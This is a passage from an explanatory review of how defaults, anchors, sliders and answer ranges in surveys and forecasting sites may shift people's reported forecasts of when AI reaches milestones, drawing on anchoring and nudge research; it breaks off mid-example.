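# How defaults and anchors in forecasting tools shape beliefs about AI timelines

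## What are AI timelines, and what counts as an anchor or a default?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as the ability to do every job that people do. Researchers collect timelines in surveys, compute them with models and take them from forecasting websites. No such event has happened yet, so forecasters have little to check a date against. The date a person gives may therefore depend partly on what the form or website showed first, such as a year already filled in, a range of answers or somebody else's forecast.

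Officials, investors and laboratory heads use timelines to set policy, allocate capital and plan research, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave a chance of at least 10% that world-changing AI would arrive within 20 years as one reason the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made AI risk a high priority. People planning a career also use timelines to judge whether a doctorate or a book will be useful in time.

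### One curve, several dates

A date like "2034" summarizes a full timeline, which gives the probability that AI will first reach the milestone in each year. Adding these probabilities from the first year onward produces a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that AI will have reached the milestone by the end of each year. Here is an invented example from a forecaster writing in December 2026.

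| Period | Chance of arrival in each single year | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 7% | 10% |
| 2029 | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 9% | 29% |
| 2031 | 7% | 36% |
| 2032 | 6% | 42% |
| 2033–2034 | 4% | 50% |
| 2035–2040 | 2.5% | 65% |
| 2041–2050 | 1.5% | 80% |
| 2051–2070 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Never | | (the remaining 10%) |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2029, but this forecaster gives AI only a 20% chance of getting there by the end of that year. The median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2034. The 10% point is 2028 and the 90% point is 2070, so the middle 80% of the forecast covers more than forty years.

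*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short forum post, explains that an ordinary average does not exist here because there is some probability that AI never arrives. Averaging over only the cases where it does arrive gives about 2037. The same person could therefore answer 2029, 2034 or 2037 without changing their beliefs. The post suggests that most people probably mean the median, but a commenter reports usually thinking of the mode, which tends to be earlier.

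Real curves also have this lopsided shape. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, discusses one from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI soon. It shows when he expects AI systems to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, its 10% point is 2027, and its 90% point is some time after 2050. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar curves. He also thinks that most of the public takes a named year to be when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving at least two points on the curve for similar reasons.

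### What the forecast is of

A curve must also refer to a specific event, and these events differ more than their names suggest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines two events used in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among people who publish at leading AI venues. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so they could be met even if employers had not yet bought the machines.

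That instruction is easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues describe the FAOL forecast as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording rules out that reading. HLMI also has a second meaning. In 2016, Karnofsky used the term for AI that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human, a much less demanding standard than doing every task better and more cheaply than humans.

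Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Karnofsky defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In his more detailed definition, a system could qualify by doing all the work of the scientists behind such a transition, by performing, at similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or most wages in 2016, or by driving the transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons. A system might do one of these while lacking many human abilities. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it. Ord uses the term differently, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

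Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most loosely defined of these terms. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use, including HLMI and transformative AI, and use the term to mean roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also distinguish the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the date when products put it to wide use and the date when it measurably changes the economy or national security. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

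### Where timelines come from

In a survey, researchers ask people to mark points on their own curve. ESPAI does this in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, the form gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent says how many years it will take to reach each one. The forecaster in the table would write 2, 8 and 44. In the fixed-years format, the form gives the dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the same forecaster would write probabilities of 55%, 74% and 90%. Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and average the curves. Both sets of answers describe the same beliefs, so in principle the format should not matter.

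An interactive model calculates a timeline from assumptions that visitors can change. The AI Futures Model (AI Futures, 2025) starts from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete and extends the trend, allowing for slower growth in computing power and for AI speeding up AI research. Some of its inputs are based on data, and its makers call the rest "intuitive guesses". They also distinguish the model's output from their own views. One of them, Eli Lifland, got a median of late 2030 from the model with his own inputs, then moved it to mid 2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for data shortages, which the model leaves out.

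Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold collect forecasts from many people, reward accuracy through scoring rules or market prices, and display the combined result, called the crowd forecast. Someone must eventually decide whether the event happened, so a platform needs criteria that a person can check. Sarma and colleagues think this requirement narrows the definition of the event and probably makes platform dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

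### Four things that can go on with one slider

On a hypothetical web page, the question "When will AI be able to automate all work?" appears above a slider that runs from 2026 to 2100 and is set to 2040 when the page opens. Small print under the slider reads "Median answer last year: 2055".

The 2040 date is a default, the value recorded if the visitor changes nothing. Someone who clicks "submit" straight away is recorded as expecting full automation in 2040, whatever they think. The 2055 date is not a default, because nothing is recorded if the visitor ignores it. It can still act as an anchor, a number shown before or during a judgment that shifts the answer towards it.

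The idea of anchoring comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which proposed that people often estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually not far enough, so different starting points lead to different answers. The starting value may come from the wording of the problem or from the person's own incomplete calculation. Later work often leaves adjustment out of the definition. For example, *Anchoring without scale distortion* defines the effect as a judgment shifting towards a value the person considered earlier.

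The same number can be both a default and an anchor. A visitor who never touches the slider leaves the default of 2040 in place, while one who thinks "later than that" and stops at 2046 may have used 2040 as an anchor. Last year's median, mentioned in the small print, is also information, so someone who knows little about AI may be sensible to move towards it. A random number carries no information about the answer, which makes it a cleaner test of anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman generated theirs by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects.

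The response scale is the set or range of available answers, here 2026 to 2100. It limits what people can report, so visitors can't choose 2150 or "never" on the slider. It may also influence their answers if they think the endpoints show what the designers consider reasonable, or treat the midpoint (2063) as a normal answer.

A framing effect is a difference in answers between two versions of a question that the designers meant to ask the same thing. For example, one version might ask about "all work" and another about "every occupation", or one might ask for the year of full automation and another for the chance of it by 2040. Anchors can be part of the explanation. Tversky and Kahneman noted that asking for values at set probabilities and asking for probabilities at set values are formally equivalent ways to elicit a person's probability distribution, but that they suggest different starting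 points. People asked for a value naturally begin from their own best estimate, while people asked for a probability may begin from the value printed in the question or from fifty-fifty.

AI modellers also use "anchor" to mean a measured or estimated quantity to which they fit a model, most often the amount of computation a human brain performs. "Reference quantity" is a safer name for this, because the quantity is an explicit premise of the model and its use does not imply that anyone's judgment has drifted.

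### Why chance has to decide who sees what

Suppose the slider on a forecasting page starts at 2040 and most answers fall near that year. The starting position may have influenced the answers, or the designer may have chosen 2040 because most visitors already favored it. Comparing the page with a rival site whose slider starts at 2060 does not help much, because the two sites may attract different people. Changing the starting position on the first site and comparing answers a month later does not help much either if a striking new AI model comes out in the meantime.

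A site can estimate how much a slider's starting year changes forecasts by choosing 2040 or 2060 at random, with equal odds, for each visitor. Let *A* be the year a visitor would give if the slider started on 2040, and *B* the year the same visitor would give if it started on 2060. The slider's effect on that visitor is *B* − *A*, which nobody can observe because each visitor sees the question for the first time only once. But with random assignment, the average answer in the 2040 group estimates the average of *A* across all visitors, and the average answer in the 2060 group estimates the average of *B*. The difference between the two group averages therefore estimates the average effect. Influences such as profession, optimism and recent news are balanced between the groups except for chance differences, which matter less as the groups grow.

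Grace and colleagues use this design in ESPAI. They give random subsets of respondents different versions of a question. To limit confusion, they give each person either fixed years or fixed probabilities throughout.

Randomly splitting people between two starting points can show that the starting points produce different answers. To tell which group is closer to what people would have typed into an empty box, an experimenter needs a third group that gets an empty box. The split also doesn't show which answers are more accurate, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know which of their two formats is more accurate.

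### A changed answer and a changed belief

Suppose the experiment clearly shows that visitors whose slider starts on 2060 give dates five years later, on average, than other visitors. The starting position caused the difference, but it is still unclear what it changed.

If visitors really have come to expect automation later, the change should also show up in the bets they would accept or in the answers they give a week later on a blank form.

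The two groups may instead have read the question differently. People who see a slider starting on 2060 could take "automate all work" to mean that machines actually take over the jobs, while people who see one starting on 2040 could take it to mean only that machines are able to. The two groups would then be answering different questions while holding the same beliefs about the world. *Rating Scales*, by Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, examined this kind of shift with a question about success in life, where the label "not at all successful" may mean something different next to a 0 than next to a −5.

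The remaining possibility is that the slider changes how a visitor converts a belief into a year, but not the belief itself. The visitor might have only a vague sense that full automation is "not soon, but within my working life", and has to turn this into a year. Psychologists call the general version of this idea the scale distortion theory of anchoring. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* gives the example of someone who estimates a raccoon's weight in pounds and then a giraffe's. The first estimate changes the number of pounds they give for the giraffe, but not how heavy they imagine it to be. The theory predicts no such shift if they first rate the raccoon on a seven-point scale instead. Whether the theory explains anchoring in general is disputed, and *Anchoring without scale distortion* argues that it does not easily do so.

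When a slider has a default, an experimenter first has to rule out the possibility that some visitors left it in place without making a judgment. For the other visitors, asking the question again in another form can partly separate the remaining explanations. If the default changed their beliefs, the effect should carry over to a page with no slider that asks for the chance of full automation by 2045. If it changed how they use the scale of years, the effect should mostly disappear on that page. If they misread the question, the effect should shrink once the page states that full automation only has to be feasible.

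## How strongly does a shown number pull an estimate?

In the best-known test of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether a percentage, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then asked for an estimate. The wheel could stop only on 10 or 65, though the number looked random (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott, *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, 2025). The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

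A starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from the result, which was smaller for the ascending group.

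A stated probability can also pull an estimate. In another experiment, most people chose to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven draws succeed only 48% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the choice to people starting from 90% and not adjusting down far enough, which would also make them too optimistic about projects that need many steps to go right. If full automation by 2040 required seven independent breakthroughs, each 90% likely, a forecaster should put it at 48%, but this result suggests many would go higher.

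### Measuring the pull

A gap of 20 percentage points between two groups is hard to compare with a gap of 20 years. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, describe a method that allows such comparisons. A calibration group first estimates the quantity without seeing any anchor. The experimenters then choose a low anchor at the 15th percentile of this group's answers and a high anchor at the 85th, and show one or the other to new subjects. The anchoring index is

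(median answer of high-anchor group − median answer of low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

Suppose researchers ask a calibration group when AI will be able to automate all work, and the group's answers have a 15th percentile of 2032 and an 85th percentile of 2070.

| Group | Question asked first | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | None | 2045 |
| Low anchor | Will it be before or after 2032? | 2040 |
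| High anchor | Will it be before or after 2070? | 2056 |

The index is the gap between the two groups' medians divided by the gap between their anchors. Here it is (2056 − 2040) ÷ (2070 − 2032), or about 0.42. It would be 0 if both groups gave the same median and 1 if their medians were as far apart as the anchors. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, it is 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36.

The calibration group also lets researchers measure each anchor's effect separately. The low anchor, 2032, moved the median from 2045 to 2040, which is 5 of the 13 years between the calibration median and the anchor. The high anchor, 2070, moved it to 2056, which is 11 of the 25 years. Medians suit AI timelines because some people answer "never", which can't be averaged with a year. Researchers can still find a median year as long as fewer than half the group give that answer.

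The index for a question depends on which anchors the experimenter picks. In July 2024, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked Israeli adults how likely a recession was that quarter, after asking one group whether the chance was higher or lower than 5% and another group whether it was higher or lower than 40%. The two groups' average answers differed by only 3.5 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the experiment on new people with anchors of 10% and 80%, the difference grew to 16.1 points. Dividing each difference by the distance between the anchors gives indexes of roughly 0.10 and 0.23, which are approximate because they use averages, not medians.

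The first pair of anchors failed because both were below what most people already believed. A further experiment used 51 anchors, from 0% to 100%. Every anchor between 0% and 40% led to an average answer of about 43%. Answers were most sensitive to anchors between 40% and 55%, close to what people thought without prompting, and levelled off above 90%. Across the full range, the average moved only from about 42% to 63%. If estimates of AI dates respond similarly, a group that already expects automation around 2045 might give much the same answers whether it sees 2028 or 2032, but different answers depending on whether it sees 2040 or 2055.

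### Does the effect replicate?

Anchoring has replicated unusually well, while many other famous findings in psychology have failed when other laboratories repeated them. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reported on the Many Labs project, which repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. The project included four anchoring questions, about the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest, the distance from San Francisco to New York and the number of babies born each day in the United States. All four produced a statistically significant effect in every sample.

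The effects were also very large. Cohen's *d*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, was 2.42, 2.23, 1.79 and 1.17 for the four questions, against 0.93 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's original study. Part of the difference may come from how the original figure was calculated, since Klein and colleagues had to derive it from an average correlation across 15 questions.

But the replication also changed the procedure. The forum post *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* explains that Many Labs told people whether the quantity was above or below the anchor, instead of asking them. People told that Chicago has more than 200,000 inhabitants gave an average estimate of about 1 million, and people told that it has fewer than 5 million gave an average of about 3 million. Both statements are true and useful to someone who knows little about Chicago, so it is reasonable for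 them to influence an estimate. The project therefore shows that numerical hints reliably move estimates, which is a weaker result than showing that arbitrary numbers do.

The largest review of the field is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten. They combined 2,601 effects, including 1,280 that compared a high anchor with a low one, and found an average gap of 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). If answers followed a bell curve, the median person in the high-anchor group would give a higher answer than about four fifths of the low-anchor group. They also found extensive publication bias, which inflates the average because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. The effect stayed large after they corrected for this.

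Results vary a lot around the average, and about 94% of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it described a different quantity (such as a weight before a question about height), or when people saw the number without having to consider it.

The evidence is weakest for this last kind, called incidental anchoring. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that nearby numbers could shift the answer to a question even when they were unrelated to it. The blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) disputes the finding, and adds that David Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attempt to replicate anchoring by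 numbers flashed too briefly to notice also failed. So there is little reason to worry that a price in an advertisement beside an AI survey will shift anyone's forecast, but this does not apply to a date in the question itself, such as "before or after 2040?"

### Four explanations

Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens. The main explanations make different predictions about when it should be strong.

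| Explanation | What happens after the question "before or after 2040?" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | The person starts from 2040, moves towards a believable year and stops too soon | Hurry or distraction strengthens the effect |
| Selective accessibility | The person considers whether 2040 could be right, which brings to mind reasons why it could | The effect is specific to the quantity compared, and can last |
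| Scale distortion | 2040 changes how early or late other years seem | The effect spreads to other answers on the same scale and soon fades |
| Taking a hint | The person assumes that someone chose 2040 for a reason | The effect shrinks if the number is obviously random |

Röseler and colleagues turned the first explanation into a formula. In it, a person moves away from the anchor in fixed-size steps, pausing between them, and stops after a certain number. Someone who starts at 2040 and adds five years every two seconds, up to four times, will end at 2060. If the experimenter interrupts after five seconds, they will have taken only two steps and will answer 2050. Time pressure should therefore leave answers closer to the anchor.

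Röseler and colleagues found no evidence that time pressure strengthens anchoring in four preregistered studies (they published their plans beforehand) with 898 people in total. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was either half or twice the true length. The high figures raised estimates by an average of 1,567 kilometres, but people with a two-minute limit were not significantly more affected than people with no limit. In another, a time limit cut the average response time from about 10 seconds to 4 without significantly changing the effect. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

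This is good evidence against the simple stepwise version, though adjustment might happen too fast for a time limit of several seconds to interrupt it. People might also stop early for reasons unrelated to time. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that they dislike adjustments that seem extreme. Under this account, someone who starts from 2040 and leans towards 2090 might stop at 2070 because fifty years feels like too big a move, however long they have to think.

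Selective accessibility was for years the leading explanation for the effect of anchors supplied by an experimenter. In one experiment that supports it, an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of the gate's height much more than estimates of its width. Scale distortion does not easily explain this difference, since both answers are in metres. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues found a similar pattern when the same people answered questions on several topics. A high anchor for the chance of a recession had no detectable effect on later estimates of how effective flu vaccines are, while an anchor about vaccines moved those estimates by 14 points. They conclude that selective accessibility is right and scale distortion is wrong. However, people answered an unrelated question between the two topics, so a brief distortion might have worn off. Röseler and colleagues consider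 selective accessibility falsified, because key experiments behind it have not replicated.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* comes closest to separating the explanations, because it tested many of their predictions together in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. Giving people a second mental task strengthened anchoring, as the adjustment account predicts. Making the anchor less informative about the answer weakened the effect, which fits the idea that people take the number as a hint. A page break between anchor and estimate made little or no difference. The researchers conclude that the results fit adjustment, and accounts based on noise in people's judgments, better than they fit selective accessibility.

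Even the result on mental load is in doubt. Röseler (2024) describes three replications with 657 people in which anchoring appeared as expected, but neither mental load nor a warning about anchors changed its strength. The finding that informative numbers pull estimates more strongly has broader support, from both the metastudy and Schley and Weingarten's review, and may explain the huge effects in Many Labs. It is also the most relevant finding for AI timelines, where the years people see usually come from surveys, models or well-known researchers. Taking the number as a hint can't fully explain anchoring, though, because Tversky and Kahneman's subjects watched the wheel spin and were still affected.

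### Are experts protected?

Anchors also sway experienced professionals. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) mailed a case description to family doctors in Iowa, and 191 replied. The case was a woman with a cough, chest pain and ambiguous test results. Some doctors were asked whether her chance of having a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) was more or less than 1%, and others whether it was more or less than 90%. When they then estimated the chance themselves, the doctors who saw 1% gave an average of 23%, and those who saw 90% gave 53%.

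Dividing this 30-point gap by the 89 points between the anchors gives 0.34, close to the figure for the United Nations question. Telling some doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers and might contact them did not reduce the effect. However, the doctors were not told that the number they saw, 1% or 90%, had been chosen at random, so they could have taken it as a hint about the case.

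Anchors can also affect experts. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, describes how a prosecutor's demand influenced the sentences chosen by trial judges with an average of more than 15 years of experience. Röseler and colleagues also cite experiments in which arbitrary numbers affected legal decisions and house-price estimates by experts.

These professionals were all working on cases with little decisive evidence, so knowledge may still reduce an anchor's effect in other cases. Someone who knows that Chicago has 2.7 million inhabitants does not need an anchor. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a question were less affected, and Klein and colleagues suggest that differences in local knowledge may explain why their anchoring results varied between samples. Neither study assigned knowledge at random, so some other difference between the people could explain the results.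 *What have I just done?*, however, reports that anchors influenced people's judgments of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgments of other people's, even though they presumably knew more about their own.

On the adjustment account, people move away from an anchor only until they reach a year that seems plausible, so anchors should have a stronger effect on people who are less certain. Suppose one forecaster finds anything from 2035 to 2045 plausible, while another finds anything from 2030 to 2080 plausible. The first stops at 2035 when starting from 2027 and at 2045 when starting from 2100, a gap of 10 years. The second stops at 2030 and 2080, a gap of 50 years. Each gap equals the width of the forecaster's plausible range. Plausible ranges for AI timelines often span decades, so on this account the estimates should be easy to anchor.

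Doctors and judges are not forecasters, and none of these studies tested people with a record of accurate predictions. Practice at forecasting might help people resist anchors, for example by giving them a habit of starting from historical frequencies. But it would be hard to identify resistant people in advance. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, analysed more than 50,000 estimates and found that scores meant to show who is easily anchored are mostly too unreliable to do so.

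### Do anchors change beliefs?

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues built a research method on the premise that they do. The method is for finding out whether a belief causes a decision, such as whether thinking that other people give a lot to charity makes someone give more. A correlation can't settle this, because generous people may both give more and assume that others do. The researchers' solution is to shift the belief with a randomly assigned anchor and check whether the decision follows. With two anchors, the estimate is

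effect of belief on decision = (average decision in high group − average decision in low group) ÷ (average belief in high group − average belief in low group).

This works only if the anchor affects the decision solely by changing the belief. In the charity experiment, people first said whether the average household gives more or less than a set amount each year, which was 120 shekels for one group and 12,000 for the other. They then estimated the actual amount, and the high anchor raised the typical estimate more than fivefold. Finally, they said how much they would donate if they won 100,000 shekels. The researchers calculate that believing others give ten times as much multiplies the intended donation by 1.9, or by about 1.6 when they repeated the study with new people.

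The recession results are less consistent. Using the 10% and 80% anchors, the researchers estimate that each extra point of recession risk added about half a point to people's estimates of national unemployment risk and a quarter of a point to their estimates of their own risk. People gave both estimates as percentages. When they instead chose from worded options, such as whether unemployment would "somewhat increase", the anchor had no significant effect. It also didn't make them significantly more pessimistic about their household finances on a similar scale.

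If people had really become more worried about a recession, their worded answers should have shifted too. They may instead have carried a high or low number over from one percentage question to the next related one. The charity result has the same weakness, because both the estimate and the intended gift were amounts in shekels. Simple copying of numbers can't explain everything, because the recession anchor didn't change the vaccine estimates. Still, the effect on beliefs may be smaller than the calculations imply.

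Asking people again later gives better evidence of whether their beliefs changed. The researchers invited people back to answer the recession and charity questions without an anchor, and 895 returned, after an average of 8.8 days. People who had seen the high recession anchor still gave answers 4.7 points higher than people who had seen the low one, down from 16.1 points at first. In the charity experiment, the high-anchor group's typical estimate fell from almost seven times the low-anchor group's to about twice. The effects were similar for people who returned after 5 to 9 days and after 10 to 14 days.

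A temporary distortion of the scale would not last that long. But people might have remembered their first answer and repeated it to be consistent, without thinking about the economy in the meantime. Older studies differ on how quickly the effect fades. In two that Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues cite, Mussweiler (2001) found no apparent decline after a week, while Blankenship and colleagues (2008) found a significant decline, which was smaller among people who had been able to think carefully when they first answered.

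In Brewer and colleagues' study, the doctors estimated the risk of an embolism and then chose what to do next, from waiting to ordering scans to treating the patient immediately. Doctors who gave higher estimates generally chose more aggressive treatment. But the two anchor groups chose almost identical treatment on average, despite the 30-point gap in their estimates. In a second experiment, HIV-positive patients estimated the chance that a partner had been infected after a condom broke. The anchors moved their average estimate from 43% to 64% but did not change the action they recommended.

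The doctors seem to have formed an impression of how sick the patient was, with the anchor mainly affecting the number they attached to it. However, the treatment measure had only three levels, and 112 of the 174 doctors in the analysis were at the middle one, so it could have missed a modest change in belief. Together with the follow-up results, this suggests that anchors have some lasting effect, but a smaller one than the immediate shift in an answer implies.

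### What carries over to dates decades away?

In one of the classic experiments, Jacowitz and Kahneman asked what year the telephone was invented, with 1850 and 1920 as anchors. Röseler and colleagues reused the question only for practice and left the answers out of their analysis. The date is also known, and some people will remember it. The recession question was a real forecast, but its deadline was less than three months away.

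The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI timelines. Someone asked whether full automation will come before or after 2040, and then to name a year, goes through the same two steps as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects. The range of plausible answers is wide, and the number shown seems to have been chosen for a reason. The size of the effect is much harder to predict. If forecasts within each group had a standard deviation of 20 years, the average effect in Schley and Weingarten's review would be about 16 years, but with a standard deviation of 5 years it would be only 4. Timeline forecasts have long tails, so a few very late answers could greatly change the standard deviation.

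Anchoring may also make a timeline too narrow, if people start from their best estimate and adjust too little when giving its extremes. For example, a forecaster whose best guess is 2035 might put the 90% point at 2050 when their knowledge would justify 2070. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman review, the true value fell outside people's 98% range about 30% of the time. In their own test, one group gave 10% or 90% points for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds that each was too high or too low. The odds should have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. Events that the first group had given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, which shows overconfidence. The second group was underconfident, giving an average chance of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time.

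None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to see an early or a late year before they estimated when AI would reach some milestone. Each experiment also used a single exposure and followed people for two weeks at most. People who follow AI forecasting may see the same few dates every week for years, and a one-off experiment can't show whether the effect of those dates builds up or people learn to ignore them.

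## How do defaults, sliders and answer ranges change reported answers?

Unlike an anchor, a default can change survey results without influencing anyone's judgment. Slider tick marks and listed date ranges can also change the results, even though neither suggests a particular answer.

### How strong are defaults?

Most research on defaults is about decisions. European countries that register people as organ donors unless they object have registration rates nearly 60 percentage points higher than countries where people must sign up, according to a comparison that Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) describe in *The effectiveness of nudging*. *Default pull* gives an example from car insurance. Drivers in Pennsylvania had the full right to sue after an accident unless they chose a cheaper policy that limited it, and 75% paid to keep it. In New Jersey the limited policy was the default, and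 20% paid for the full right. Countries and states differ in many other ways, though, so these comparisons can't show how much of each gap the default caused.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 results from studies with 73,675 people. Each study compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. Making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies of yes-or-no choices, this came to about 27 percentage points. But the results varied far more than chance would explain. Defaults significantly increased uptake in 46 of the 58 results, had no significant effect in ten, and significantly reduced uptake in two.

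Mertens and colleagues reviewed defaults and eight other kinds of "nudge", a change to the context of a choice that leaves all the options open. They estimated an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations for defaults and 0.45 (later corrected to 0.43) for nudges overall. In a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) estimated that the overall average falls to 0.04 after accounting for unpublished studies, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.14.

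Maier and colleagues analysed defaults only as part of a broader group of "structure" nudges, although that title is often taken as a verdict on defaults. The group also includes changes to the range of options and to their consequences. Their estimate for the group was 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the odds were about three to one in favour of an effect.

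The correction is also in dispute. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, while the correction assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve. A bell curve centred near zero must include about as many nudges that backfire as nudges that work, so the model implies that researchers left many failures unpublished. That may be true, but the published results would look much the same if nudges rarely backfired, with most having small effects and a few having large ones. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the true effects that are positive average 0.26.

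*Meaningless Means #1* (2022), a post on the blog Data Colada, argues that neither average means much. The largest effect on food choices in the data, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a cafeteria where customers who were served 50% more pasta ate more. The post also suggests that researchers may not bother to publish studies of defaults because everyone expects defaults to work. Jachimowicz and colleagues found some sign of this when their check for missing studies suggested that eight studies with large effects were missing. Adding them would raise the average to 0.80, but Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution because such checks are unreliable when results vary so much.

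Research on behaviour change more broadly finds small average effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, which combines earlier reviews, puts the average effect at 0.063 after correcting for publication bias, according to its summary in New Economics Papers (2025). It also found large unexplained differences. But an average across reminders, food labels and pension plans is little help in predicting the effect of a date on a slider. Studies of defaults themselves give good reason to think that defaults often change decisions, though the size of the effect is hard to predict for any new case.

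### Why do people stay with a default?

Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three explanations. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read the default as the designer's recommendation. And they can come to judge the other options by comparison with it. A Pennsylvanian who considers the cheaper policy thinks about losing the right to sue, while a New Jersey driver thinks about gaining it. People generally dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size.

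Two trained coders rated how strongly each explanation was likely to apply to each study, based on its design. Defaults had larger effects in studies where the coders saw more endorsement or a clearer reference point. The effort of opting out made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against the effort explanation, because the coders were guessing what participants had experienced and because opting out was easy in most of the studies. Real-world defaults can be much harder to opt out of. In Chile, for example, people who did not want to be organ donors could at first tick a box when renewing their identity card, but later had to provide a notarized statement.

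The effect of a default may also depend on how long people have to think. In four experiments and four pilot studies, *The Limits of Defaults* found that people favored the default option when they had to decide quickly, but did so little or not at all when they had longer. By contrast, Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time pressure on anchoring. If the result for defaults also holds for forecasts, a preset year should influence answers more in a two-minute poll than in a survey that experts spend an hour on.

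### From choices to estimates

These studies all asked people to make decisions rather than estimates. In 20 of the 58 results, people decided how much to donate or invest instead of answering yes or no, and the default's effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of decision.

The three explanations apply differently to forecasts than to insurance choices. Loss aversion doesn't apply to a slider set to 2040, because moving it doesn't mean giving up anything, as changing a default insurance policy does. Endorsement could matter more for forecasts, because most visitors to a forecasting page know less about AI than they assume the designer does, while drivers know something about their own finances and can ignore a designer's advice. Effort could also matter more, because a careless forecast in an anonymous survey has no consequences for the respondent, while a careless choice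 of insurance costs money.

Defaults can also influence estimates partially, because people can move only part of the way from the default on a scale of years, which they can't do in a yes-or-no choice. But even without any anchoring, people who never move the slider can produce a large difference between experimental conditions, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that a quarter of visitors expect full automation by 2040, half by 2056 and three quarters by 2072, with forecasts spread evenly between those dates. Suppose also that a random fifth of visitors never touch the slider, and the rest enter exactly what they believe.

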